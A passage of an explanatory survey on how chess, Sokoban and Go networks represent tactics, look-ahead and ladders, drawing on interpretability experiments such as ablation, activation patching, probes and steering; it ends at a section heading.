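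The most direct test of whether a network recognises a tactic as one pattern or assembles it from parts comes from David Litman, who described experiments on knight forks in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in July and August 2026. The posts were not peer reviewed. The experiments used the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, while it was imitating very strong players, rated 2700.

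The test used 500 knight moves from online games. Each move attacked the enemy king and queen together, and no piece could take the knight. Suppose the black king is on g8 and the black queen on c8, and White moves a knight from d5 to e7, attacking both. If the queen is removed, the same move only gives check, and if the king is moved to h8 instead, it only attacks the queen.

Litman used these edits to compare the whole fork with its halves. To follow the calculation through the network, he used the "logit lens", which takes the activations partway through and feeds them to the final step as if the remaining layers did not exist. This produces a logit for each move, the raw score that the network would normally turn into a probability. He recorded the first point at which the knight move's logit passed a fixed threshold. For most forks, this happened right after the attention layer in the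 sixth of the network's eight blocks:

| What the knight move does | Edit to the board | Share first passing the threshold at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives check and attacks the queen | None | About 92% |
| Only gives check | Remove the queen | About 70% |
| Only attacks the queen | Move the king | 32% |
| Neither | Both edits | 6% |

The percentages describe the layer at which the move's score rises, not how strongly the network favours the move. The network settling on its preferred move at that layer does not fully explain them. The second-best move in the original positions first passed the threshold there only 18% of the time. About 70% of the moves that only gave check passed the threshold at that layer, although they were the network's first choice in only 172 of the 500 positions. Check clearly accounts for more of the effect than the attack on the queen.

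### What addition would look like

If the network assembles a fork by adding its parts, the logits should add up. Litman measured the departure from addition with an interaction term:

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

Suppose the knight move scores 1 when it neither gives check nor attacks the queen, 3 when it only gives check, and 2 when it only attacks the queen. The check adds 2 and the attack adds 1, so simple addition predicts 4 for the fork. If the fork does score 4, I is zero. A template that responded only to the complete fork would push the score above 4 and make I positive.

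The measured interaction was close to zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. Litman concluded that the network's representation of forks is "predominantly compositional". He added that the final rise, if it is real, could be where a dedicated fork feature acts.

That rise may matter more than it seems, because an extra 1.5 logits multiplies a move's odds against any alternative by e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5. The way a fork works also gives a reason to expect an interaction near the end of the calculation in a network that has learned the tactic. A check by itself may achieve nothing, and a queen under attack can usually move away. The fork wins the queen because Black has to deal with the check first. A network that only added the value of a check to the value of attacking a queen would not account for this.

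The near-zero values in earlier layers are weaker evidence than they look, because the logit lens detects only information already in the form the final step uses. The network might combine the two threats earlier in another form and convert the result later. The edits also change more than the fork. Removing a queen alters the material balance and the value of every other move, and moving the king can change which squares are safe. In the posts' running example, the knight's check is also checkmate, so attacking the queen adds nothing.

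A clear interaction would not prove that the network stores the fork as a template, because a rule that assembles the fork from parts would also produce an interaction if it tested for a check and an attack on the queen, then gave a bonus when both were present. Perfect addition would show only that the two halves are separate. The network could still recognise each half with hundreds of templates for particular squares.

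### The head that seemed to detect forks

An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes separately which squares to read from. Litman ablated the heads of the sixth block one at a time on 100 forks. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, and the fork was no longer the network's top move in 62 positions. Ablating any other head in the block lowered the logit by at most 0.14 and changed the top move in at most 11 positions.

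An attention head in Maia-3 that looked like a fork detector may only find squares a knight's move apart, which would make it matter for knight forks even if it had nothing to do with forks in general. Every move in the experiment was a knight move, and the head's attention pattern was shaped almost exactly like one. The head could find these squares using a bias that Maia-3 adds to its attention, which depends on the geometry of the board. The network builds this bias by mixing stored tables, each with a number for every pair of squares. Monroe and colleagues call the tables templates, although they describe relations between squares and contain no pieces.

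Forks by pawns provided the deciding test. A pawn that attacks a king and queen wins the queen for the same reason as a knight, but ablating head 5 changed the logits of such moves by only 0.10 on average. Further tests on knight moves that captured nothing and gave no check showed a graded effect:

| Knight move | Average change in logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Good move that makes a threat | −0.67 |
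| Good move that makes no threat | −0.30 |
| Bad move that makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad move that makes no threat | +0.78 |

A negative change means the head normally supports the move, and a positive change means the head normally suppresses it. The head supports good knight moves and suppresses bad ones, especially the "aimless" moves highlighted in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026).

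Per move, the head supports a fork almost four times as strongly as it suppresses an aimless knight move. It is mainly a suppressor in the sense that it suppresses moves more often than it supports them, because aimless knight moves are far more common than forks. The first ablation showed that knight forks depend on the head. It could not show that the head detects forks, because it included no forks by other pieces and no other kinds of knight move.

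### Why depth gives a different answer

In the September paper, Litman used a larger version of Maia-3, with 23 million parameters, to study which layers matter for a fork as the network imitates stronger players. For each position, he ablated each of the 128 attention heads in turn and calculated an average depth by weighting each head's layer number by how much its ablation changed the move's logit. If ablating a head in layer 2 changed the logit by 3 and ablating a head in layer 6 changed it by 1, the average depth would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

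As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased for every type of move that *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports. The same board edits separated the forks into parts:

| Forking piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Sum of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | +0.86 | +0.40 | +0.34 | +0.74 |
| Bishop | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.47 |
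| Rook | +0.52 | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.63 |

The figures measure shifts in depth, in layers, not how strongly the network represents a fork. The paper notes that the knight's shift of 0.86 is greater than 0.40 and 0.34 combined, and calls this consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. But by the same test, a rook fork would be less than the sum of its parts.

Because the shift is a change in average depth, a fork's shift should be compared with the range between its parts' shifts, not with their sum. Suppose a fork's logit were the logit for the check plus the logit for the attack on the queen. If the heads' effects on the two parts added up without cancelling, the fork's average depth would lie between the depths of the parts. If each part also kept the same relative weight at every rating, the shift for a knight fork would lie between 0.34 and 0.40. The actual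 shift is more than twice as large, and the shifts for bishop and rook forks also exceed those of both their parts. The evidence against simple addition is stronger than the comparison with 0.74 suggests, and it holds for bishops and rooks as well as knights. Pawns are an exception, since their forks shifted by about the same amount as their checks alone.

Most of the shift for the separate parts may have little to do with check or the queen, since even knight blunders shifted by 0.32 layers. Knight moves that attacked two pieces other than the king and queen shifted by 0.56, more than either part of the royal fork alone. Double attacks therefore seem to involve deeper heads, even without check. This favours a general calculation about double attacks over a template for one pair of pieces.

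This is compatible with the near-zero interaction in the smaller network. One experiment measured the strength of a move's score at each layer, and the other measured which heads affect its final score. A network could add the two halves of a fork with almost no interaction through most of its layers and still need late heads to combine them. Neither measurement shows how the network stores the result, and the paper leaves open whether sparse features would reveal a separate unit for forks.

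The individual heads suggest that the network divides a fork into parts other than check and queen attack. A head in layer 2 contributes roughly the same amount to forks by all four pieces at every rating. In a sample position, it seems to connect valuable pieces that stand near each other on diagonals. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at high ratings as at low ones, and account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The layer 5 head attends along knight's moves, often from a valuable piece to a square where a knight could fork it and another piece. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head finds pieces that might be forked, and the later ones work out whether a knight can do it. These descriptions are based on attention patterns, the same kind of evidence that first made head 5 in the smaller network look like a fork detector.

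## Does a chess network recognise threats by looking ahead?

The forks in Litman's experiments are complete after one move. Other tactics gain an advantage only several moves later, and strong networks often find those without any search. BT4, the Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100 while choosing every move in a single pass. These wins do not show whether BT4 matches familiar arrangements of pieces or works out the moves that follow.

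Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d4, a bishop on a2 and a knight on e5, and Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. The bishop covers g8, so Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and the white rook gives checkmate on h4.

A network could have learned that a knight check on g6 tends to win when the king is in the corner behind two pawns, a bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Or it could work out that the pawn will have left h7 and that a rook on h4 will then attack the king. Only the second method is look-ahead. If White had a pawn on g4, the rook could not reach h4 and White would lose the knight. Either method could get this case right, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. The probes for mate threats in AlphaZero's network leave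 the same ambiguity.

### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps of a look-ahead calculation. They studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It scores each move from the activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. They guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

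They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. Each side's moves count separately, so in the example the knight's move to g6 is the first move, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's move to h4 the third.

To remove easy puzzles, they used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They also kept only puzzles where the full network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

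This selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

### Replacing the activations on one square

The main experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. The researchers first altered each puzzle slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. In the example, the pawn on g4 does this. They ran the network on both boards, then ran it on the original again, but at one layer replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board. If the probability of the winning move fell sharply, the network relied on the information stored at that square in that layer.

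A program generated the altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network. The aim was to find differences that a simple heuristic would overlook.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This averaged only 0.55.

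In early layers, the altered square mattered most, because it was the only square whose input differed between the two boards. In late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network scores that move there. Neither result is surprising. The evidence for look-ahead comes from the middle layers, where the third move's square was important even though it may be empty and is not part of the move the network is about to choose.

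The second move's square showed no comparable effect of its own. The researchers suggested that this may be because the opponent's reply is obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

### Heads that connect present and future moves

When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. As this head updates the landing square of the first move, it often reads from the landing square of the third move. In the example, that would carry information from h4, where the rook gives mate, to g6, where the network scores the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time".

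This connection had the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the reduction was smaller in most. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. When the first two moves landed on different squares, however, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect, so this connection seems to matter mainly in sacrifices.

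The network also has heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular type of piece. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 of these for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They then stopped the heads that matched the piece making the third move from reading that move's landing square. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information away from h4, except along the link back to d4, where the rook starts.

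This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose continuation was longer than three moves. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. No rook is on h4 when the network chooses, so the result suggests that the network uses the lines along which a rook on that square would attack.

Such heads probably do simpler work as well. Head 5 in Maia-3 looked like a fork detector until Litman tested it on other moves. The evidence here is more specific than an attention pattern, because the effect depends on blocking both the right square and the right type of piece.

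### Reading the third move with a probe

The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. For each square y, it computes a score:

s(y) = (Uh<sub>y</sub>) · (Vh<sub>1</sub>) + c

Here h<sub>y</sub> is the list of 768 activations on square y, h<sub>1</sub> is the list on the landing square of the first move, and c is a constant. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the dot product compares them. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each list separately. Attention heads compare squares in much the same way, and head 12 inspired the probe's design.

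After layer 12, the probe chose the right square in 92% of puzzles it had not seen in training. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone could not have computed most of the answers.

The 92% figure applies to difficult puzzles that the network solves and in which the reply is fairly forced, so it does not measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The random copy also lacks everything else that training produces, such as features for squares where a rook could give check. A probe might combine several such features to pick out the third move's square.

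### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had little effect, and a probe predicted the seventh move only slightly better from this network than from a random one. Seven moves therefore seems close to the limit of this network's look-ahead.

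The strength of the effect depended on where successive moves landed:

| Landing squares of three successive moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent moves to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece the opponent has just moved | Weakest |

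The same order held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. In some puzzles, head 12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz concluded that the network applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line. One would expect this if the network can reuse a procedure, which would take less storage than a separate pattern for every sequence.

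The mechanisms vary considerably from case to case, though. Head 12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer mattered more in lines that did not. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. It is not obvious why a general procedure for playing moves forward would treat these cases differently.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle. Cruz looked for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and had a clear continuation for both. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as should happen if the network's support for each first move depends on that move's continuation. However, the groups of puzzles shown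 contained only 36 to 111 examples, and comparing two candidate lines is a much more limited task than searching a tree of them.

Look-ahead is a less natural explanation for the results on the opponent's moves. Probes could read these moves with high accuracy, but patching their squares had no strong direct effect. In one set of puzzles, the fourth move in the line, made by the opponent, was also harder to read than the fifth, made by the player, although a program that played the line out in order would need the fourth before it could choose the fifth. The network may instead mark promising squares for its own pieces without working through every reply. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

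### Correct moves that later layers abandon

A network may compute the right continuation and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens on the same Leela network to see which move it would choose after each layer. To make the method work with Leela's design, they zeroed the contributions of all later layers but kept the normalisation steps. The resulting players improved with depth, from a rating of 1,082 after layer 10 to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

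In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network's preferred move changed across its layers from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. At the final layer, it was the correct knight sacrifice. In another mate-in-two puzzle, the preferred move at an intermediate layer was correct, but the full network gave that move a probability of only 5.8%. The researchers call such cases "forgotten puzzles", and some of them are immediate checkmates.

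They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using criteria similar to Jenner's, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the player's later moves after the correct first move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and the network preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Yet its value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of them.

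Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on these failures. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single connection in head 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the mate in two mentioned above, zeroing it reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

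The forgotten puzzles may have another explanation, because middle layers favour checks and captures. Most of these puzzles are solved by a check or capture, so a middle layer could pick the right move without working anything out. Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention layer, when only one feed-forward layer remained. The second result comes from puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection in head 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. It stayed first in the other 70%, either because of other look-ahead connections or because of simpler preferences.

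To find out what displaces the correct moves, the researchers used concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change each concept's score on average. Moves favoured by earlier layers tended to attack the enemy king and create threats, while those favoured by later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Lin and colleagues suspected a similar preference for safety when BT4 undervalued a mate in one.

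The researchers then steered the network by adding a direction to its activations that made it respond less to the opponent's threats. The share of 10,000 general puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that each recovered move came from look-ahead. With a fixed setting on the general set, steering solved 519 extra puzzles but lost 129 that the network had previously solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. It follows that about 45% of the extra solutions came from puzzles that no layer had solved, so making the network bolder does more than restore answers it had already found.

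Leela's policy learns to match how often search visits each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training objective does not favour the safe moves in these positions. Such positions probably never occurred in training, so a preference that usually helps carried over to cases where it does harm.

Later researchers have cautiously accepted both findings. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses them to argue for a different way of training chess networks that play without search, but notes that the overriding was observed in a smaller network than its own. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* also describes Leela as having learned look-ahead. Neither paper repeats Jenner's interventions on a new network. Cruz and Sandmann's team repeated them, but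 on the same Leela network that Jenner's team used. However, Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have a much clearer account of look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks they studied learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. These networks are recurrent, meaning they keep some activations from one time step to the next. At each step, they run the same three layers three times before acting.

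In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

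These plans improved with more computation, even without new information about the puzzle. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar agent sometimes gives itself extra time to compute by walking in circles at the start of a level. Its activations predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance.

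Bush's team also changed the agent's plans by adding the probes' directions to its activations. They built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent plan to take the long one. At the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square. They classified 59 of them as path channels. In a path channel for rightward pushes, a high number on a square means that a box there will later go right.

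When a box has to move several squares to the right to reach its target, the network first activates the "right" channel near the box and near the target. Each time the layers run, learned weights extend the activation forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two stretches meet. Other weights connect one direction to another so that the route can turn. A wall produces negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing it so that an alternative can form. If two routes remain, the direction with the stronger activation on the box's square suppresses the other.

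To test these labels, the researchers erased what different channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 path channels. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four networks they had trained separately.

The network's weights shift a plan by one square in the direction of a push, so they contain part of a rule of the game. This makes the network the best example of a learned dynamic model, but it does not build a series of future boards. Its plan is a map of directions that fills in over time, much like the check detector in which influence spreads from the rook along the file until a piece absorbs it.

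Recurrence lets a network reuse the same weights at every stage of a plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents that used roughly equal computation per step. The best recurrent agent had four layers and outperformed the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. Leela's chess network cannot repeat its layers, so it must fit any look-ahead into 15 layers with different weights. This may help explain why the seventh move shows up so faintly.

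### Look-ahead or learned tactical associations?

A sceptic could explain the chess results without look-ahead. Training might have taught Leela thousands of tactical associations, such as sacrificing a knight on g6 when a rook is ready to reach the h-file. That association would involve several squares, including h4. Patching h4 would then damage the association, and a probe could identify h4 as the next important square, even though the network had never computed what happens after the pawn captures.

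Neither high puzzle scores nor the probe's 92% accuracy counts against this reading. Patching alone rules out only a crude version of it, in which the network goes straight from the whole arrangement to a move and the third move's square has no separate role. Sandmann's steering results are also compatible with associations, since a preference for safety could suppress a move however the network had arrived at it.

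The experiment on piece-movement heads is harder to explain by memorisation. If the network had memorised the complete tactic, blocking a rook's lines from an empty square should not matter so much more than blocking a bishop's. Cruz's finding that similar mechanisms handle the third and fifth moves also points to reusable parts. Someone who thinks the network relies on associations can reply that these parts are themselves learned features, such as one for squares where a rook could give check, and that the network combines them without following a sequence of moves. The dependence on sacrifices and checkmates, and the weak role of the opponent's replies, fit this explanation fairly well.

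The main question is whether the network updates the board as it looks ahead. In the example, a rook on h4 gives no check while the pawn is still on h7. To find the mate by look-ahead, the network would have to treat h7 as empty after the capture, whereas an association could find it even with the pawn still there. Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann's team all looked for the squares of future moves, and none of them reported testing whether the network updates the board in this way. The Sokoban studies went further because researchers could read a rule for movement in the weights and use it to extend the network's abilities. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that lengthen a path 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

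## How do Go programs recognise atari, ladders and connected groups?

A rook's check involves two pieces and at most six squares between them. Atari, the nearest equivalent in Go, can involve a group of stones of any size and shape, and whether the group escapes may depend on one stone on the far side of the board. Programmers can write exact rules for this, but a network that learns from games may learn only an approximation of them. Researchers have found a situation in which such an approximation causes programs that are normally far stronger than any human to lose.

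### Groups, liberties and ladders

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The usual board has 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour, connected along the lines, form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

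An eye is an empty point or small area that a group surrounds. An opponent can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because filling either one would leave the other open. Players call such a group alive.

A ladder is a series of ataris, each of which leaves the defender only one escape. Suppose White has a stone on D4 of a 9 × 9 board, Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3, and it is Black's turn. The white stone has two liberties, D5 and E4.

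| Black gives atari on | White escapes to | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | E4 | E5, F4 |
| F4 | E5 | E6, F5 |
| E6 | F5 | F6, G5 |
| G5 | F6 | F7, G6 |

The zigzag continues towards the top right-hand corner until White plays J8. The group is then at the edge of the board with one liberty, J9, and Black plays there on the nineteenth move, capturing all ten stones.

If White also has a stone on G7, the ladder fails. Black's fifth atari is on F7, and White's reply on G6 joins the group to the stone on G7. The group then has three liberties, so Black cannot put it straight back in atari. The stone on G7 is called a ladder breaker; on C7 it would have made no difference. Black needs to know whether the ladder will work before starting it, because a failed ladder leaves Black's own stones scattered and weak. Reading a ladder to the end on a full-size board can take about 60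 moves, according to xela in the Go forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*.

### Exact rules for atari and ladders

Four templates are enough to detect a single stone in atari away from the edge. The stone has four neighbouring points, and each template checks that a different one is empty and that enemy stones hold the other three.

Larger groups make this impractical. Ten stones can form 36,446 different connected shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately, and in each shape any of the neighbouring points might be the last liberty. By comparison, 896 templates covered every rook check against a white king.

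Conventional programs therefore count liberties with a procedure that works for groups of any shape. The program starts from any stone in the group and looks at the neighbouring points. It adds each empty point to a list of liberties and each stone of the same colour to a list of stones to examine, skipping anything already listed. It then moves on to the next stone on the list.

The skipping is essential because a liberty shared by several stones in a group counts only once, as *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains. If eight stones form a ring around one empty point in the middle of an otherwise empty board, each stone has two empty neighbours. These add up to 16, but the group has only 13 liberties because four of the stones share the point in the centre.

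Programs usually recognise ladders by playing out the moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, takes each group with one or two liberties and tries the ataris and escapes on a copy of the board. Each turn offers so few choices that even a long ladder takes little time to check. Ladders therefore suit a dynamic model, unlike atari, which suits a symbolic one.

### Influence and pattern libraries

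In the late 1960s Albert Zobrist wrote the first program to beat a human beginner at Go. It gave each black stone the value 50, each white stone −50 and each empty point 0. It then went over the board four times, each time adding 1 to a point for every neighbour with a positive value and subtracting 1 for every neighbour with a negative value. An empty point next to a lone black stone has the value 1 after the first pass, and by the fourth pass the stone's influence extends four points away.

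Zobrist's program used these values to divide the board into areas that each side controlled, then chose moves by matching stored patterns. The calculation is a continuous dynamic model. It cannot detect atari, because a stone with one liberty starts with the same value as a safe stone.

GNU Go, an open-source program that volunteers developed mainly in the 1990s and 2000s, relied heavily on handwritten patterns. Each pattern was a small diagram with symbols for friendly stones, enemy stones, empty points and points that could hold anything. A pattern could also require, for example, that the opponent be able to capture a marked stone, which the program tested by searching ahead through possible moves.

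A pattern can occur at any of the 361 points and in eight orientations, so testing 1,000 patterns one at a time would take almost three million comparisons per position. GNU Go avoided this by compiling its patterns into a finite automaton, a table of states with rules for moving between them. Starting from one point, the matcher read the surrounding points in a spiral, and the contents of each point determined the next state. Each state listed the patterns that were now complete, so one pass tested the whole library, although this required a larger table.

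Later researchers collected patterns automatically. In 2006 David Stern and colleagues extracted them from 181,000 expert games, recording the stones around each move in windows of increasing size. For every legal move in a new position, their program found the largest window that matched a stored pattern, then ranked the moves by what it had learned about those patterns. Its first choice was the expert's move in 34% of test positions. There are often more than 200 legal moves, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

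In 2007 Rémi Coulom got a similar result, 34.9%, from only 652 games. He treated each move as a team of features, which might include a local pattern, closeness to the previous move and an escape from atari. Each feature f has a strength γ<sub>f</sub>, and the probability of move m is

P(m) = ∏<sub>f in m</sub> γ<sub>f</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>f in k</sub> γ<sub>f</sub>

where k runs over all the legal moves. Suppose there are three. One has features of strength 6 and 2, which multiply to 12, and the others have single features of strength 3 and 1. The first move then has a probability of 12 / 16 = 75%. Because features combine by multiplication, the program can rate a combination it has never seen, which helps to explain why Coulom needed so few games. With these patterns, his program Crazy Stone reached the level of the strongest conventional programs on the full-size board.

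These libraries are probably the most successful use of templates in any board game, but they did not replace exact rules. In Coulom's system, ordinary code checked whether a move gave atari or escaped from it, and whether a ladder would capture the stones anyway. Training set only the weight given to each of these facts.

### What AlphaGo and KataGo give their networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, still used a large pattern library. To estimate who was winning, it played quick games to the end, choosing moves with a simple formula that combined 109,747 features. Of these, 69,338 were 3 × 3 patterns and 32,207 were diamond-shaped patterns of twelve points near the previous move. The formula predicted only 24.2% of expert moves but took about two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for AlphaGo's policy network.

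AlphaGo's policy network received 48 grids of numbers. Some gave the number of liberties each group had, others gave the number a group would have after each possible move, and two gave the results of ladders. "Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks", which uses similar grids, describes the liberty counts after each move as perhaps its program's only look-ahead. AlphaGo's network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with all 48 grids and 55.7% with just the stones and recent moves, though DeepMind found that small gains in accuracy could make a large difference to playing strength.

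AlphaGo Zero (2017) was given no precomputed information about atari, ladders or connected groups. Its input was 17 grids showing only the raw state of the game, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It also did without the quick simulated games that the earlier AlphaGo played, and the patterns used to choose moves in them. It became much stronger than that program. DeepMind was surprised that it learned to handle ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

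KataGo went back to supplying some of the answers. Its creator, David Wu, listed its inputs in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019):

| Grids | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | The board and the stones of each colour |
| 3 | Stones whose group has one, two or three liberties |
| 4 | Stones that a ladder would capture (now and on the two previous turns), and moves that start a successful ladder |
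| 2 | Areas that a player would keep even by passing every turn |
| 6 | The last five moves, and moves that would illegally repeat a position |

So half of the 18 grids contain the results of calculations about liberties, ladders or life. Later KataGo networks use a revised input format, version 7, which keeps the liberty and ladder grids. This format is still used outside the project. For example, sanderland's *vibego-b7c106nbt* describes a small network, trained to imitate one of KataGo's, that takes 14 of the format's grids. In 2026 KataGo also released transformer-based networks, which may not use exactly the same inputs.

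Since KataGo's network receives every atari as an input, a probe that detected atari in it would reveal little, as with Stockfish's threat inputs.

### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, takes 18 input grids that record only the stones at the last eight time steps and whose turn it is. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du chose it over KataGo because of these simpler inputs and studied how its largest network, with 40 blocks of 256 channels, detects ladder breakers.

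Du made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the same ladder, but only one had a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it (both figures are geometric means). Du then copied activations from the run with the breaker into the run without it, and measured how far the logarithm of the probability moved towards its value with the breaker. A score of 100% would mean that the copied activations accounted for the whole difference.

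Replacing a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks scored 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall in the move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel scored only 15.7%. Information can travel two points per block, and channel 118 distinguished the boards almost as soon as information about the ladder breaker could have reached the ladder.

Channel 118 seems to record whether a stone stands in a certain diagonal direction. It does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel barely did. Later blocks must therefore combine the channel's output with evidence that there is a ladder to break. The network has split the problem into parts, and the part that handles breakers does not depend on playing the ladder out from its first move.

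The network's channel 118 handles ladders running in one of the four diagonal directions, and the other directions appear to have similar channels, so the network has not learned one rule for all ladders. It also judged ladders poorly when the starting position contained a shorter or longer stretch of ladder than the two lengths Du used. Du suspected that long ladders are too rare in training, since players seldom play them out. A program that tried the moves on a copy of the board would handle ladders of any direction or length.

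The origin of the signal is less clear. Du traced 154 combinations of block and channel that help produce it, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the difference between the boards.

### Liberties, eyes and territory inside networks

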